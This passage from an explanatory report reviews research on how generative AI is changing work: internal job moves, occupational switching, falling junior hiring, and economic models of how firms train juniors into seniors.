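Some Danish workers took on new tasks. Among chatbot users, about 17% reported entirely new tasks if their employers had promoted the tools, compared with 8% if their employers had not. About 42% of the new AI-related tasks involved producing content, 35% involved checking the AI's output or ensuring it was used properly, and 26% involved fitting AI into existing work. Not all of the new work was an opportunity. Many teachers' new task was detecting homework written by AI, and 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot reported extra work because of chatbots.

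Humlum and Vestergaard linked the survey answers to monthly government records of earnings, hours and occupation. Chatbot users earned 4% to 9% more than similar non-users, but they already earned more before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and the gap did not widen detectably afterwards. The estimates rule out an average effect on earnings or hours of more than 2% within two years. Humlum and Vestergaard detected no effect on earnings even among people who used chatbots daily or said they saved over an hour a day. Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not hire or lose staff at different rates from other workplaces.

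#### A bank that freed its staff's time

Firms often hope that staff will use the time AI saves them to do harder and more valuable work. *Reorganizing Work Inside the Firm*, a preliminary study by Brandimarti, Minni and colleagues (2026), tested whether a similar shift happened at a Colombian bank with more than 10,000 employees. The technology was a mobile banking app, not generative AI. Launched in 2018, it let customers open accounts and take out small loans. The bank promised not to lay anyone off and hoped that its account managers would move on to more complex products.

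They didn't. Account managers completed about 11% more transactions, but the increase was in simple products. The reason may lie in how the bank judged them. Brandimarti and colleagues represent an account manager's performance score as

S = *a*·(simple products) + *b*·(complex products) + *c*·(small-business loans),

where *a*, *b* and *c* are the weights that the bank gives to each kind of work. The app made simple products quicker to sell and left the weights alone, so the easiest way to raise the score was to sell more simple products. From January 2021, the bank told one branch after another that small-business loans now mattered most. In effect, it raised *c* and lowered *a*. It did not change the pay scheme.

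| Kind of work | After the app, all account managers | After the new criteria, newer staff | After the new criteria, long-serving staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple products | Rose | Rose | Fell |
| Complex products, such as mortgages | No clear change | Rose | Fell |
| Small-business loans | No clear change | Rose | Rose almost as much |

Long-serving staff could evidently learn to make small-business loans, but they did less of everything else to make room. Newer staff increased their output of all three. Brandimarti and colleagues think long-serving staff had less spare capacity because they had established routines and clients. Good managers sped up the change, mainly among newer staff.

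The study probably overstates how reluctant people were to switch. Before 2021 only specialists could complete small-business loans, so account managers could hardly have moved into that work after the app arrived, even if they wanted to. The flat sales of mortgages and investments are better evidence of reluctance. The researchers also dated the reform in each branch from the first small-business loan that an account manager completed, which guarantees some initial increase in lending, although lending stayed higher afterwards.

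Nobody in this study had to change occupation, but the account managers still needed a clear signal before they changed their mix of work. A payroll clerk who is appraised on how many payslips she processes will probably use the time a chatbot saves her to process more of them.

#### Skills that firms advertise for less

Firms also change who does what by hiring for different skills. *Skill Deprioritization* (Devigili, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) compared job adverts from 1,820 listed American companies in the year before and the year after ChatGPT's launch. Relative to firms less exposed to AI, the more exposed firms advertised 23% less for skills in dividing work into tasks and 21.3% less for skills in coordinating it. They also advertised less for skills in monitoring performance and dealing with operational problems. Demand for skills in assigning people to tasks, designing incentives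 or resolving conflicts showed no clear change. The declines grew after the release of GPT-4.

Few companies could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within a year, so Devigili and colleagues read the job adverts as early signs of what firms expected AI to do. The adverts also don't show work that firms give to their existing staff. A company that gives its coordination work to someone in payroll, for example, doesn't need to advertise for a coordinator. The results are therefore better evidence of what outside applicants need to offer than of who can move within the firm.

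*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) uses job adverts to study how the work that firms hire for is changing. It attributes about 39% of the change in adverts' exposure to AI to firms redesigning the tasks within a given kind of job, about 52% to firms advertising for a different mix of jobs, and the remaining 9% to both changes happening together. If that split is roughly right, a good deal of the adjustment happens without anyone changing job title and won't show up in statistics on transfers.

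### Changing occupation

Changing occupation is usually the hardest step. The clerk would have to retrain, much of her payroll knowledge would lose its value, and she might have to start thinking of herself as a different kind of worker.

Occupation was the only outcome in the Danish records that changed with chatbot use. Between ChatGPT's launch and December 2024, users' hours in their latest occupation rose by about 4% of a full-time job more than those of comparable non-users. Humlum and Vestergaard do not report how many people this represents, but it would mean about four extra switchers per 100 users if each went from no hours in the new occupation to full-time hours. A second method, which allows for trends that were already under way, gives an estimate of 1.3%, or about one extra switcher per 100 users. For daily users, that method gives 4.1%.

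The paper does not report how many of these moves were within the same employer, but it does report only a weak link between chatbot use and changing workplace. If users changed occupation noticeably more often but workplace hardly more often, many of the extra switches may have happened inside the same organisation, though this is only an inference. Some may not have been moves at all, since an employer can change someone's occupation code when the tasks of their job change.

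It is also unclear whether chatbots helped people to switch. Humlum and Vestergaard asked about chatbot use in late 2024, when many of the switchers were already in their new jobs. Someone who had just started in IT support would have many questions, and so more reason to use a chatbot than a colleague with ten years' experience. The records of chatbot users and non-users followed similar paths before ChatGPT, which makes it less likely that users were just more prone to changing jobs. But this doesn't rule out that the new job led to the chatbot use.

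The link was strongest in IT support, with some sign of it among office clerks. People can enter these jobs without formal credentials and often choose their own tools. The link did not appear among teachers or accountants, who need years of education first. This pattern fits the idea that AI helps newcomers make up for missing expertise.

The switchers' new occupations paid more on average, which accounts for about 3 percentage points of extra earnings growth, so many of these moves were not strictly lateral. Humlum and Vestergaard also report that switchers' earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. That figure is weak evidence of AI's effect, because it compares switchers with the whole workforce rather than with non-users who also switched, and people often change jobs to earn more. The paper also counts users as switchers if their hours in their latest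 occupation rose, which could include some who only worked longer hours in the same job.

The evidence on employers' role is clearer. Chatbot users changed occupation no more often where the employer encouraged chatbot use than where it didn't. Staff who had been at a workplace that encouraged it since before ChatGPT's release were no more likely to change occupation than similar staff elsewhere. If firms had been using AI to move staff into new kinds of work, these comparisons should have shown it. However, the records stop in December 2024, before most firms had AI agents.

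### Does AI make an occupation easier to enter?

Two years is a short time for people to change careers. In *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2026) use an economic model to ask what could happen over a longer period. They had AI models rate how much expertise each of 19,265 tasks requires, then rate it again assuming the worker has a capable AI assistant. AI can change what an occupation requires by taking over some tasks completely or making the remaining ones easier.

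In an invented example, an analyst's job requires an expertise score of 60, and AI lowers that to 50. If 200 people in a company score between 50 and 60, it gains 200 potential analysts. If AI lowers the requirement for the company's chief tax lawyer from 95 to 85, perhaps three more people qualify, because so few score that high. Hosseini and Lichtinger find this pattern across the economy, with the pool of newly qualified people growing with an occupation's expertise at first, then shrinking sharply near the top.

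AI can make a job harder to enter. If it takes over a payroll clerk's routine data entry and leaves only the disputed cases, the job becomes harder for a beginner.

Hosseini and Lichtinger also had AI models estimate how long it would take to retrain from each broad occupation to every other, and adjusted the results to match how often Americans switch. In their model, when AI shortens retraining, more people move into well-paid office jobs, and wage inequality between occupations eventually falls by about 9%, with roughly 80% of that drop occurring within nine years. In a simpler version of the model that also includes AI's effect on productivity, inequality rises overall, because the best-paid occupations gain most from the tools and few outsiders can enter those occupations.

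These predictions are based on AI models' ratings of what AI can do. The ratings agree with measures such as the education that jobs require, but that is better evidence about today's requirements than about how far AI will lower them. The model also assumes that people who qualify can compete for the work. In a firm, the clerk needs a vacancy, and someone has to believe that she can do the job without the analyst's help. An employer has reason to be careful, because IG's technologists wrote weaker articles than the marketers even with a good AI tool.

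### Why people turn down retraining

People may not want a new occupation even when they could enter it. In *Unwilling to Reskill?*, Delfino, Garnero and colleagues (2026) studied Italian job seekers' interest in retraining for IT or construction, two fields with plenty of jobs. An early presentation by Sadun (2023), one of the researchers, describes a sample of 1,200 people and a partnership with a large Italian job centre. The job seekers chose between descriptions of options, and the researchers used these choices to estimate how much extra pay would make up for an unattractive feature.

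Participants were willing to pay to retrain for IT but wanted compensation to retrain for construction. Their beliefs about wages and social status explained part of this difference. The most important personal factor was whether they could see themselves as the kind of person who does the job. According to Sadun's later slides, people wanted about €14 an hour more to consider training for an occupation that didn't fit their identity.

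Information about wages and job prospects helped to some extent. When Delfino and colleagues gave it to a randomly chosen group, more of them said they were interested and more took up training. It worked best for people who had been too pessimistic and whose sense of identity didn't hold them back too much.

These people were unemployed, and the study was not about AI. Employees might be even harder to persuade, since they already have an occupation and a wage to lose. But a payroll clerk who moves to analytics would keep her employer and many of her colleagues, and would still work with payroll data. An internal move may therefore feel like a smaller change than training for construction after losing an office job. Her manager could help by telling her what analysts earn and how many posts are likely to open.

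### Internal hiring and promotion

Workday sells personnel software and can see hiring at many of its customers. According to HR Brew's *Employers are failing to prioritize internal mobility, according to Workday research* (2025), internal hiring fell 8% in the first half of 2025 from a year earlier. In June, 30% of hires were internal. Promotion rates fell in 10 of the 11 industries Workday tracks, with manufacturing the exception.

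Hiring demand rose by 6% over the same period, so a shortage of openings doesn't easily explain the fall. Phil Willburn, a Workday executive, suggests that AI may be to blame, since companies have bought AI tools without training staff to use them and are looking outside for those skills. That is possible, but the data don't show it. The new openings may have been in jobs that few existing staff could do, or managers may have been reluctant to lose people while budgets were tight. A test would have to compare firms that adopted AI with similar firms that didn't, as Humlum and Vestergaard did.

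The 8% figure also combines lateral moves and promotions. An internal hire might be a clerk who becomes an analyst on the same grade or one who becomes head of payroll. If promotions fell and lateral moves held steady, employees would be gaining broader experience without higher pay. If lateral moves fell too, AI could be making people more versatile while their firms gave them fewer chances to use their new skills.

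### Software that suggests internal candidates

Many companies that want more internal moves buy an *internal talent marketplace*, a system that matches employees with vacancies and temporary projects in the same firm. According to *AI for Internal Mobility*, a guide by AIHR, which trains HR staff, the software uses CVs, performance reviews, training records and project data to infer skills that employees haven't listed. It then recommends candidates for a vacancy, including some whose skills are close to those required, and shows employees which jobs they might move to next.

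Suppose the clerk's profile mentions only payroll, but project records show that she has produced a dozen database reports. The software might infer that she can write queries and suggest her for an analytics post where nobody knows her. That would be useful, but the records don't show whether she wrote the queries herself or pasted them from a chatbot, so the system may credit her with a skill she doesn't have without AI. It can also miss a skill that she taught herself with a chatbot but hasn't yet used on a recorded project. A short test without AI would help with both problems.

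Independent evidence that these systems increase transfers is hard to find. In *AI for Talent Mobility*, Workday advertises its own product as a way to boost mobility, so it has a reason to publicise falling internal hiring. The Conference Board is enthusiastic about such systems in *AI Can Power an Internal Talent Marketplace*, but it advises firms to investigate vendors' claims carefully, since some products use AI much more than others.

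Some evidence supports advertising internal jobs openly, with or without AI. Forrester's *Could Internal Talent Marketplaces Help Us Fix Talent Mobility?* cites a study of more than 11,000 internal hires over five years at one very large company. People hired through a formal posting and interviews did better on nearly every measure of quality than those hired through word of mouth or a sponsor. An internal talent marketplace could help by showing vacancies to everyone. But if a manager simply picks the software's first recommendation, there is less competition for the job, and some of that advantage may disappear.

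Better matching also doesn't stop managers from blocking their employees' moves. SHRM's *Build an Internal Talent Marketplace to Empower Workers, Reduce Turnover* lists this "talent hoarding" among the biggest barriers to internal moves. The clerk's manager would have to replace her, while the analytics team would benefit. A firm could reward managers for staff who move on successfully, or give the payroll team a replacement before she leaves.

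Counting the transfers that came through the software would exaggerate its effect, because some of those people would have moved anyway. Others may have taken jobs that colleagues would otherwise have got. A staggered rollout across divisions would give a fairer comparison, provided the firm counted all lateral moves, promotions and resignations in each division.

### Fewer moves to other employers

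In the United States, people in occupations exposed to AI have become less likely to change employer. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, used online CVs and professional profiles to follow workers in industries such as finance and information up to June 2026. Within the same firm, the yearly rate of moving straight to another employer fell by 2.8 percentage points more in occupations with high exposure (the 90th percentile) than in those with low exposure (the 10th percentile). This difference equals 29% of the rate before ChatGPT. Workers in more exposed occupations were no more likely to leave and stay out of work.

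Starting wages fell by about 11% over the same range of exposure, so people probably weren't staying because their jobs had improved. Azar and colleagues think exposed workers have fewer good offers from other employers. Exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, not whether anyone there uses it, and something else may have affected the same occupations after 2022. The result still held when the researchers adjusted for how easily people could do each job from home.

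The study doesn't count transfers within firms, which could rise or fall. When fewer analysts leave for other companies, fewer analyst posts open up for payroll clerks. But by Acemoglu and Pischke's reasoning, an employer whose staff are less likely to leave has more reason to teach a clerk analytics. It also has less reason to promote her afterwards, because she is less likely to have an offer from another employer.

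## Where will experienced staff come from if firms hire fewer beginners?

A firm that hires a junior analyst gets reports from her this year and may get a senior analyst a few years later. If the firm can use AI to write the reports instead, it saves her salary immediately but may not miss the senior analyst until 2031. It could then hire one from a rival, but that would leave the rival short of a senior analyst. Workers seem to understand the connection. WashU's *Research highlights who wins, loses in AI-influenced job market* describes a December 2025 survey of nearly 2,000 Americans, most of whom agreed that routine junior tasks build the skills needed for more advanced work.

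American firms are hiring fewer young people into office jobs that AI can partly do. It is less clear how much of this decline AI has caused, and economists disagree about whether hiring fewer beginners now will leave firms short of experienced staff later.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, an American payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks full-time workers at a fixed set of ADP's client firms, between 3.5 and 5 million people a month, up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into fifths by how much of the work a language model could affect. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the more exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had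 kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4%. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because young people in exposed jobs started leaving or losing them more often. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks outright, and there was no similar pattern where people mostly use AI to help with tasks.

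At about the same time, interest rates rose, technology firms cut back after a boom, and remote work may have made beginners harder to train. Before adjusting for these changes, young people's employment grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates or leaving out technology firms barely changes this gap, while adjusting for remote work reduces it to 15 points. But the interest-rate measure mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss effects on offices. Lambert and Schindler, who used online profiles and job adverts, found that remote work explained much more.

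Adjusting for education halves the gap, to 9 points. The change is hard to interpret because exposed jobs have far more graduates. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge universities teach, the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. If the market for graduates weakened for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figure is closer to the truth.

Exposed jobs also did unusually well early in the pandemic. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier gain, which was gone by late 2022, but the decline continued for more than three years after that.

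From 2022 to 2024, the gap was only about 2 points in a large government survey, which could be chance, compared with 13 points in the payroll data. The two sources show similar gaps of more than 20 points in professional, information and financial services, but they differ on education, health and public administration. The decline looks real in the kinds of office that use AI most, but this evidence doesn't support applying the 19% figure to the whole economy.

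### Do the firms that adopt AI hire fewer juniors?

The payroll study compares occupations, so it can't show whether firms that use AI are the ones hiring fewer beginners. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares firms, using online résumés and job adverts from about 281,000 American employers up to March 2025. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. Adopters made up 3.7% of firms but 16% of the jobs in the data.

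Junior employment at adopters began to fall relative to other firms in early 2023 and was about 9% lower after six quarters. Senior employment continued on its earlier trend. Juniors at adopting firms became less likely to leave, but hiring fell by much more. Promotions rose only slightly, so they explain little of the decline. When Hosseini and Lichtinger aligned firms by the date of their first such advert, junior employment was about 8% lower after two years and showed no unusual decline beforehand.

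At adopting firms, tasks that AI can do also became rarer in junior adverts, but not in senior ones. There was no sign of senior tasks moving into junior adverts, even though AI helped beginners in the support centre and might have been expected to let juniors take on harder work.

The decline began only a few months after ChatGPT came out, before most firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for work they expected AI to do soon, since hiring less is easier than making people redundant later. If those firms overestimated AI, some of the jobs may come back. The early start also means that the decline may have other causes. Adopters have about five times as many employees as other firms and are more often in technology, which was already cutting back. The result holds after adjusting for industry trends and each firm's overall growth, but something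 else could still have affected juniors at adopters.

### What studies that find no effect can rule out

Most American studies that compare exposed and less exposed occupations find no clear fall in employment, and the Danish records show no detectable effect on earnings or hours. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) calculated how large an effect some of the American comparisons could have missed.

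Employed Americans spend roughly 4% to 6% of their working hours using generative AI and report saving about 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. In the period covered by one comparison, they reported saving about 0.36 hours for every hour of use. If employers had turned all the saved time into job cuts, the effect on employment per unit of AI time would also have been 0.36. The data are consistent with effects of up to 0.39, so that possibility can't be ruled out. The same is true in a second comparison, where turning all the saved time into job cuts would give an effect of 0.35 and the data are consistent with effects of up to 0.45.

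This doesn't mean that firms made such cuts. Even full conversion would have reduced total employment by only about 2%, which is hard to detect in surveys. The calculation also assumes that employment responds to AI use the same way in every occupation, and Meng and Chen made some of their choices after seeing the results. But these comparisons cover workers aged 18 to 64, so a large fall in employment among people under 26 could easily go unnoticed.

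Studies of young workers are more worrying, though they don't all agree. Meng and Chen cite census research by Tucker that found a 12.4% decline in employment among 22- to 24-year-olds and attributed up to a quarter of it to monetary policy. They report that similar relative declines occurred around the 2001 and 2008 recessions, before generative AI chatbots were available. They also cite Baird and co-authors, who found a positive link between AI and entry-level hiring. AI probably explains part of the recent fall in junior hiring, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

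### How many juniors does a firm need?

A fall in junior hiring takes years to affect the number of seniors. If the number of people becoming senior each year dropped by 19% and stayed there, and 10% of seniors left every year, there would be about 8% fewer seniors after five years and 12% fewer after ten. The real delay would be longer because most juniors take several years to become senior.

Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, built a model of this process. Juniors and seniors do the same kind of work, but seniors get through more of it. Each year a share *d_h* of seniors and a share *d_l* of juniors leave, and a junior who stays becomes a senior with probability *q*. If there are *S* seniors and *J* juniors this year, the number of seniors next year is

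(1 − d_h)·S + q·(1 − d_l)·J.

For the number of seniors to stay the same, new seniors must replace those who leave:

q·(1 − d_l)·J = d_h·S.

Dividing both sides by q·(1 − d_l)·S gives the long-run ratio of juniors to seniors:

J/S = d_h / ((1 − d_l)·q).

If a firm has 100 seniors and 10% leave each year, it must replace 10 a year. Suppose 20% of juniors also leave each year and 10% of those who stay become seniors (*q* = 0.10). Each junior then has an 8% chance of becoming a senior in a given year (0.8 × 0.10), so the firm needs 125 juniors, or 1.25 per senior. If AI helps juniors learn twice as fast, *q* rises to 0.20 and the ratio falls to 0.625. The firm then has fewer juniors than seniors, and changes from a pyramid to what Friebel and colleagues call a diamond.

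But if juniors let AI do the work and learn half as fast, as some of the programmers new to Trio might, *q* falls to 0.05 and the firm needs 2.5 juniors per senior. The firm would then be cutting junior jobs when it needs more of them.

### Why hiring freezes even if the ratio recovers

The formula doesn't include the amount of work each person does. If AI makes everyone more productive but doesn't change how fast juniors learn or how often people leave, the firm will eventually need fewer juniors and fewer seniors, in the same ratio as before. This also holds in a version of the model where juniors and seniors complement each other instead of doing interchangeable work.

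The transition is hard on juniors, however. Suppose each of the firm's 125 juniors does 1 unit of work a year and each of its 100 seniors does 2, for a total of 325 units. AI then makes everyone 25% more productive, but the amount of work stays the same. In the long run, the firm needs 80 seniors and 100 juniors. At first, though, it still has 100 seniors, who can now do 250 units. That leaves 75 units for juniors, enough work for 60 of them at 1.25 units each.

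| | Seniors | Juniors | Juniors per senior | Juniors hired that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 125 | 1.25 | 35 |
| Year 1 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Year 2 | 95 | 70 | 0.74 | 27 |
| Year 3 | 91 | 78 | 0.86 | 27 |
| Long run | 80 | 100 | 1.25 | 28 |

In a normal year, 90 of the 125 juniors stay juniors and the firm hires 35 new ones. In year 1 it has 90 juniors but work for only 60, so it hires nobody and lets 30 go. People who graduate from university that year find no openings and lose a year of learning. Friebel and colleagues call such a group a *lost cohort*. Those who graduate a year later find 27 openings, almost as many as the firm will offer in the long run.

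Matt Garman, who heads Amazon's cloud business, has called replacing juniors with AI "the dumbest thing I've ever heard" because ten years later nobody would have learned anything. In the model by Friebel and colleagues, however, the freeze on junior hiring could still make sense for the firm. The firm in this example has too many seniors throughout, so keeping extra juniors would only add to the surplus. Even when they assumed that seniors promoted from within were more productive than outsiders, firms in the model did not hire extra juniors to get more of them. Much of the harm from the freeze falls on the juniors who are shut out.

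Some firms in the model do run short of seniors. If a senior does many times a junior's work, a small surplus of seniors leaves very little for juniors to do. The firm then hires so few juniors that it later has too few seniors, which leads to a burst of junior hiring and another surplus. With the exit rates above and *q* at 0.10, these swings happen only if a senior does more than 11.25 times as much work as a junior. In Friebel and colleagues' simulation of the swings, 41% of seniors and half of juniors leave in every period. Those rates would be reasonable if a period lasted five years, but the firm would then adjust its hiring only once every five years. I therefore find the initial freeze more convincing than the repeated swings.

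The freeze also depends on the amount of work staying fixed. If AI makes the work cheaper and customers want much more of it, new firms enter. Junior hiring can then rise at first, because experienced staff take time to train.

Friebel and colleagues compared the model with job adverts from 2018 to 2025. In technology and finance, the number of junior adverts per senior advert fell after 2022, and more firms posted no junior adverts. They think this fits faster learning better than a pure productivity gain, since only faster learning lowers the ratio permanently. But in the table, a productivity gain also keeps the ratio well below its old level for several years, and three years of adverts are too few to tell a long adjustment from a permanent change.

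### Paying for training with routine work

A junior in Friebel and colleagues' model learns just by working. In practice, somebody usually has to teach her, and that person's time costs money. In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) ask why anyone would provide this training if she can leave afterwards. They answer that she does routine work in exchange while she learns. In *The AI Becker problem*, an essay in Silicon Continent, Garicano gives the example of a law firm that charges clients $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts.

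AI can now do much of that review, so clients may refuse to pay an associate's rate for it. But AI may also make a fully trained lawyer more valuable, which would make training more worthwhile. Rayo describes "a race between the two" effects (Kellogg Insight, 2026).

AI's effect on training depends on what Garicano and Rayo call the *expertise leverage ratio*. The later version of *Training in the Age of AI* defines this as the output of a fully trained person divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above *e*, about 2.72, training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. If it is lower, training gets shorter, and further progress in AI could end it.

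Suppose a trained lawyer brings in $600,000 a year, and a novice must bring in $150,000 to outperform AI. The ratio of the first amount to the second is 4, so training is safe. If AI improves until the novice must bring in $300,000, the ratio drops to 2 and training is at risk. But if the better AI also helps the trained lawyer bring in $900,000, the ratio is 3 and training is safe again.

A simplified version without AI shows where *e* comes from. The apprentice earns nothing until training ends at time *T*, and then keeps everything she produces. Let a graduate produce 1 unit a year, and let *r* be the yearly rate at which people discount future income. The apprentice can leave whenever she likes, so the master must not teach her too much too soon. At time *t*, she will stay only if what she can already produce is no more than

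e^(−r(T − t)).

If the master teaches her as fast as this limit allows, her work over a training period of length *T* is worth T·e^(−rT) to him when training begins. That value is highest when T = 1/r, which means she starts at 1/*e*, or about 37%, of a graduate's output. If AI can only do work below that level, the master can keep the same plan. If AI can do more, she has to start at a higher level to be useful, which leaves her less to learn and him less time to profit from her work. With *r* at 20%, training lasts five years when the ratio of a graduate's output to AI's is above *e* (about 2.7), about three and a half years when it is 2, and 11 months when it is 1.2.

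Shorter training might be good for juniors if they learned as much. But it also reduces what the master earns from each junior, so the master may decide not to take one on.

### Learning from a weaker expert

Training can suffer even if every beginner finds a job. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) assumes that people spend the first half of their careers as novices and the second half as experts, and that novices end up as skilled as the expert they worked for. They learn *tacit knowledge*, practical judgement that is hard to write down, which people pick up by working closely with someone who has it.

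Suppose there are 100 novices and 100 experts of varying skill. Each working expert needs five novices for routine tasks, so all the novices work for the best 20 experts. AI then takes over a fifth of the novices' tasks, so each expert needs only four. The best 20 experts now employ 80 novices, and the other 20 novices go to the next five experts. Output rises at once because AI is better at the routine tasks and more experts are working. But a fifth of the next generation has learned from weaker experts.

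Ide shows that growth then slows. If experts' skill follows a power law, in which a few people are far better than the rest, skill grows in each generation by a factor of

n^(1/α),

where *n* is the number of novices per working expert and *α* describes how rare outstanding experts are. With *α* at an invented value of 3, cutting *n* from five to four reduces growth per generation from 71% to 59%.

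The displaced novices would pay to stay with the best experts, but they have no savings, can't borrow against what they will learn, and can't accept a wage below zero. The experts therefore ignore part of the value of the training places they cut.

AI could also lead the best experts to take on more novices in total, if it saves them enough supervision to run more projects. Ide thinks the early evidence fits displacement better, but nobody has yet tracked where the affected juniors went. Anecdotally, some graduates have joined mid-sized firms that used to struggle to attract them. A count of junior jobs would include those graduates but would not show any loss in what they learn.

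### Where the models disagree

If AI does more of the routine work and nothing else changes, firms freeze hiring and then return to their old ratio of juniors to seniors, according to Friebel and colleagues. In the same scenario, Garicano and Rayo warn that experts may stop training juniors, while Ide finds that just as many juniors are trained, but by experts who are weaker on average.

The main reason is that they make different assumptions about how juniors learn. In Friebel and colleagues' model, juniors learn automatically by working, and a junior has the same chance of becoming a senior whichever expert she works with. Garicano and Rayo let the expert decide how much to teach, so training stops if it isn't worthwhile for the expert. Like Friebel and colleagues, Ide treats learning as automatic, but he limits it to what the expert knows, which makes the choice of employer crucial. He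 also assumes that wages adjust until every novice has a job, so his basic model can't produce the kind of fall in junior employment seen in the payroll data.

If juniors could pay for training, perhaps with student loans, that would ease the problem in Garicano and Rayo's model and in Ide's. But it would do little to prevent the hiring freeze in Friebel and colleagues' model, which happens because firms have more seniors than they need.

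Shen and Tamkin's trial casts doubt on the assumption that people learn by doing their jobs even when AI does much of the work. Garicano and Rayo's assumption may also hold less well now, since a junior can get many explanations from a chatbot that once had to come from her boss. If so, experts have less control over what she learns, but also less to offer in exchange for her routine work. A chatbot is probably a poor substitute for the tacit knowledge that matters in Ide's model.

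### Redesigning junior jobs

For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed six experienced software engineers and eight students or recent graduates in South Korea. They conclude that seniors working with AI now do the small fixes and routine coding that once went to juniors. The students and graduates had not yet started their careers, so the evidence about workplaces comes mostly from the six engineers. Yu and Moon want universities and employers to design a path for juniors, but they did not test one.

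One option is to protect some junior tasks from AI. A payroll firm could have each trainee write one query in five by hand, then check it with AI. If a query takes three hours by hand and half an hour with AI, reserving 20 queries a year adds 50 hours of work per trainee. The formula gives a rough idea of what the benefit might be. If heavy use of AI would halve *q* from 0.10 to 0.05, a firm with 80 seniors would need 200 juniors instead of 100 to replace those who leave. The extra juniors would do useful work, so avoiding the need for them would save less than 100 full salaries, but the saving could still be well above the cost of 50 hours per trainee.

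The firm should check that the tasks it reserves for trainees teach them something. Another year of routine work such as copying figures between spreadsheets doesn't make anyone a better analyst. Finding out why two payroll totals differ is better practice, because the trainee has to form a theory and test it. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that reserving debugging may be more useful than reserving typing code.

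Another option is to have juniors work near experienced colleagues. Ide cites research in which Emanuel and co-authors studied a large American company that closed offices and later called staff back. Younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues got more feedback and later wrote better code. Other employers also became more likely to hire them away, the risk Becker described.

Firms can also change how seniors spend their time. In the European call centre, data on every call seemed to help trainers teach new agents. An accounting firm could similarly use AI to pick out the three decisions in a trainee's file that a partner most needs to discuss with her.

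A redesigned job could also start juniors on harder work. A new associate might check an AI's contract summary against the contract instead of drafting the summary herself, and then explain the risks to the client. That would suit a firm whose clients won't pay for drafting. But checking a summary is hard for someone who has never drafted one. She might do better if she drafted the first few herself and a senior colleague went through her early checks with her.

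Somebody has to pay for that colleague's time. When clients paid for the associate's routine work, they were partly paying for her training without thinking of it that way. If AI does that work, the firm can charge more for its senior lawyers, pay the associate less at first, or accept a lower profit until she is trained. Public money could also help pay for training, as it does for German apprenticeships.
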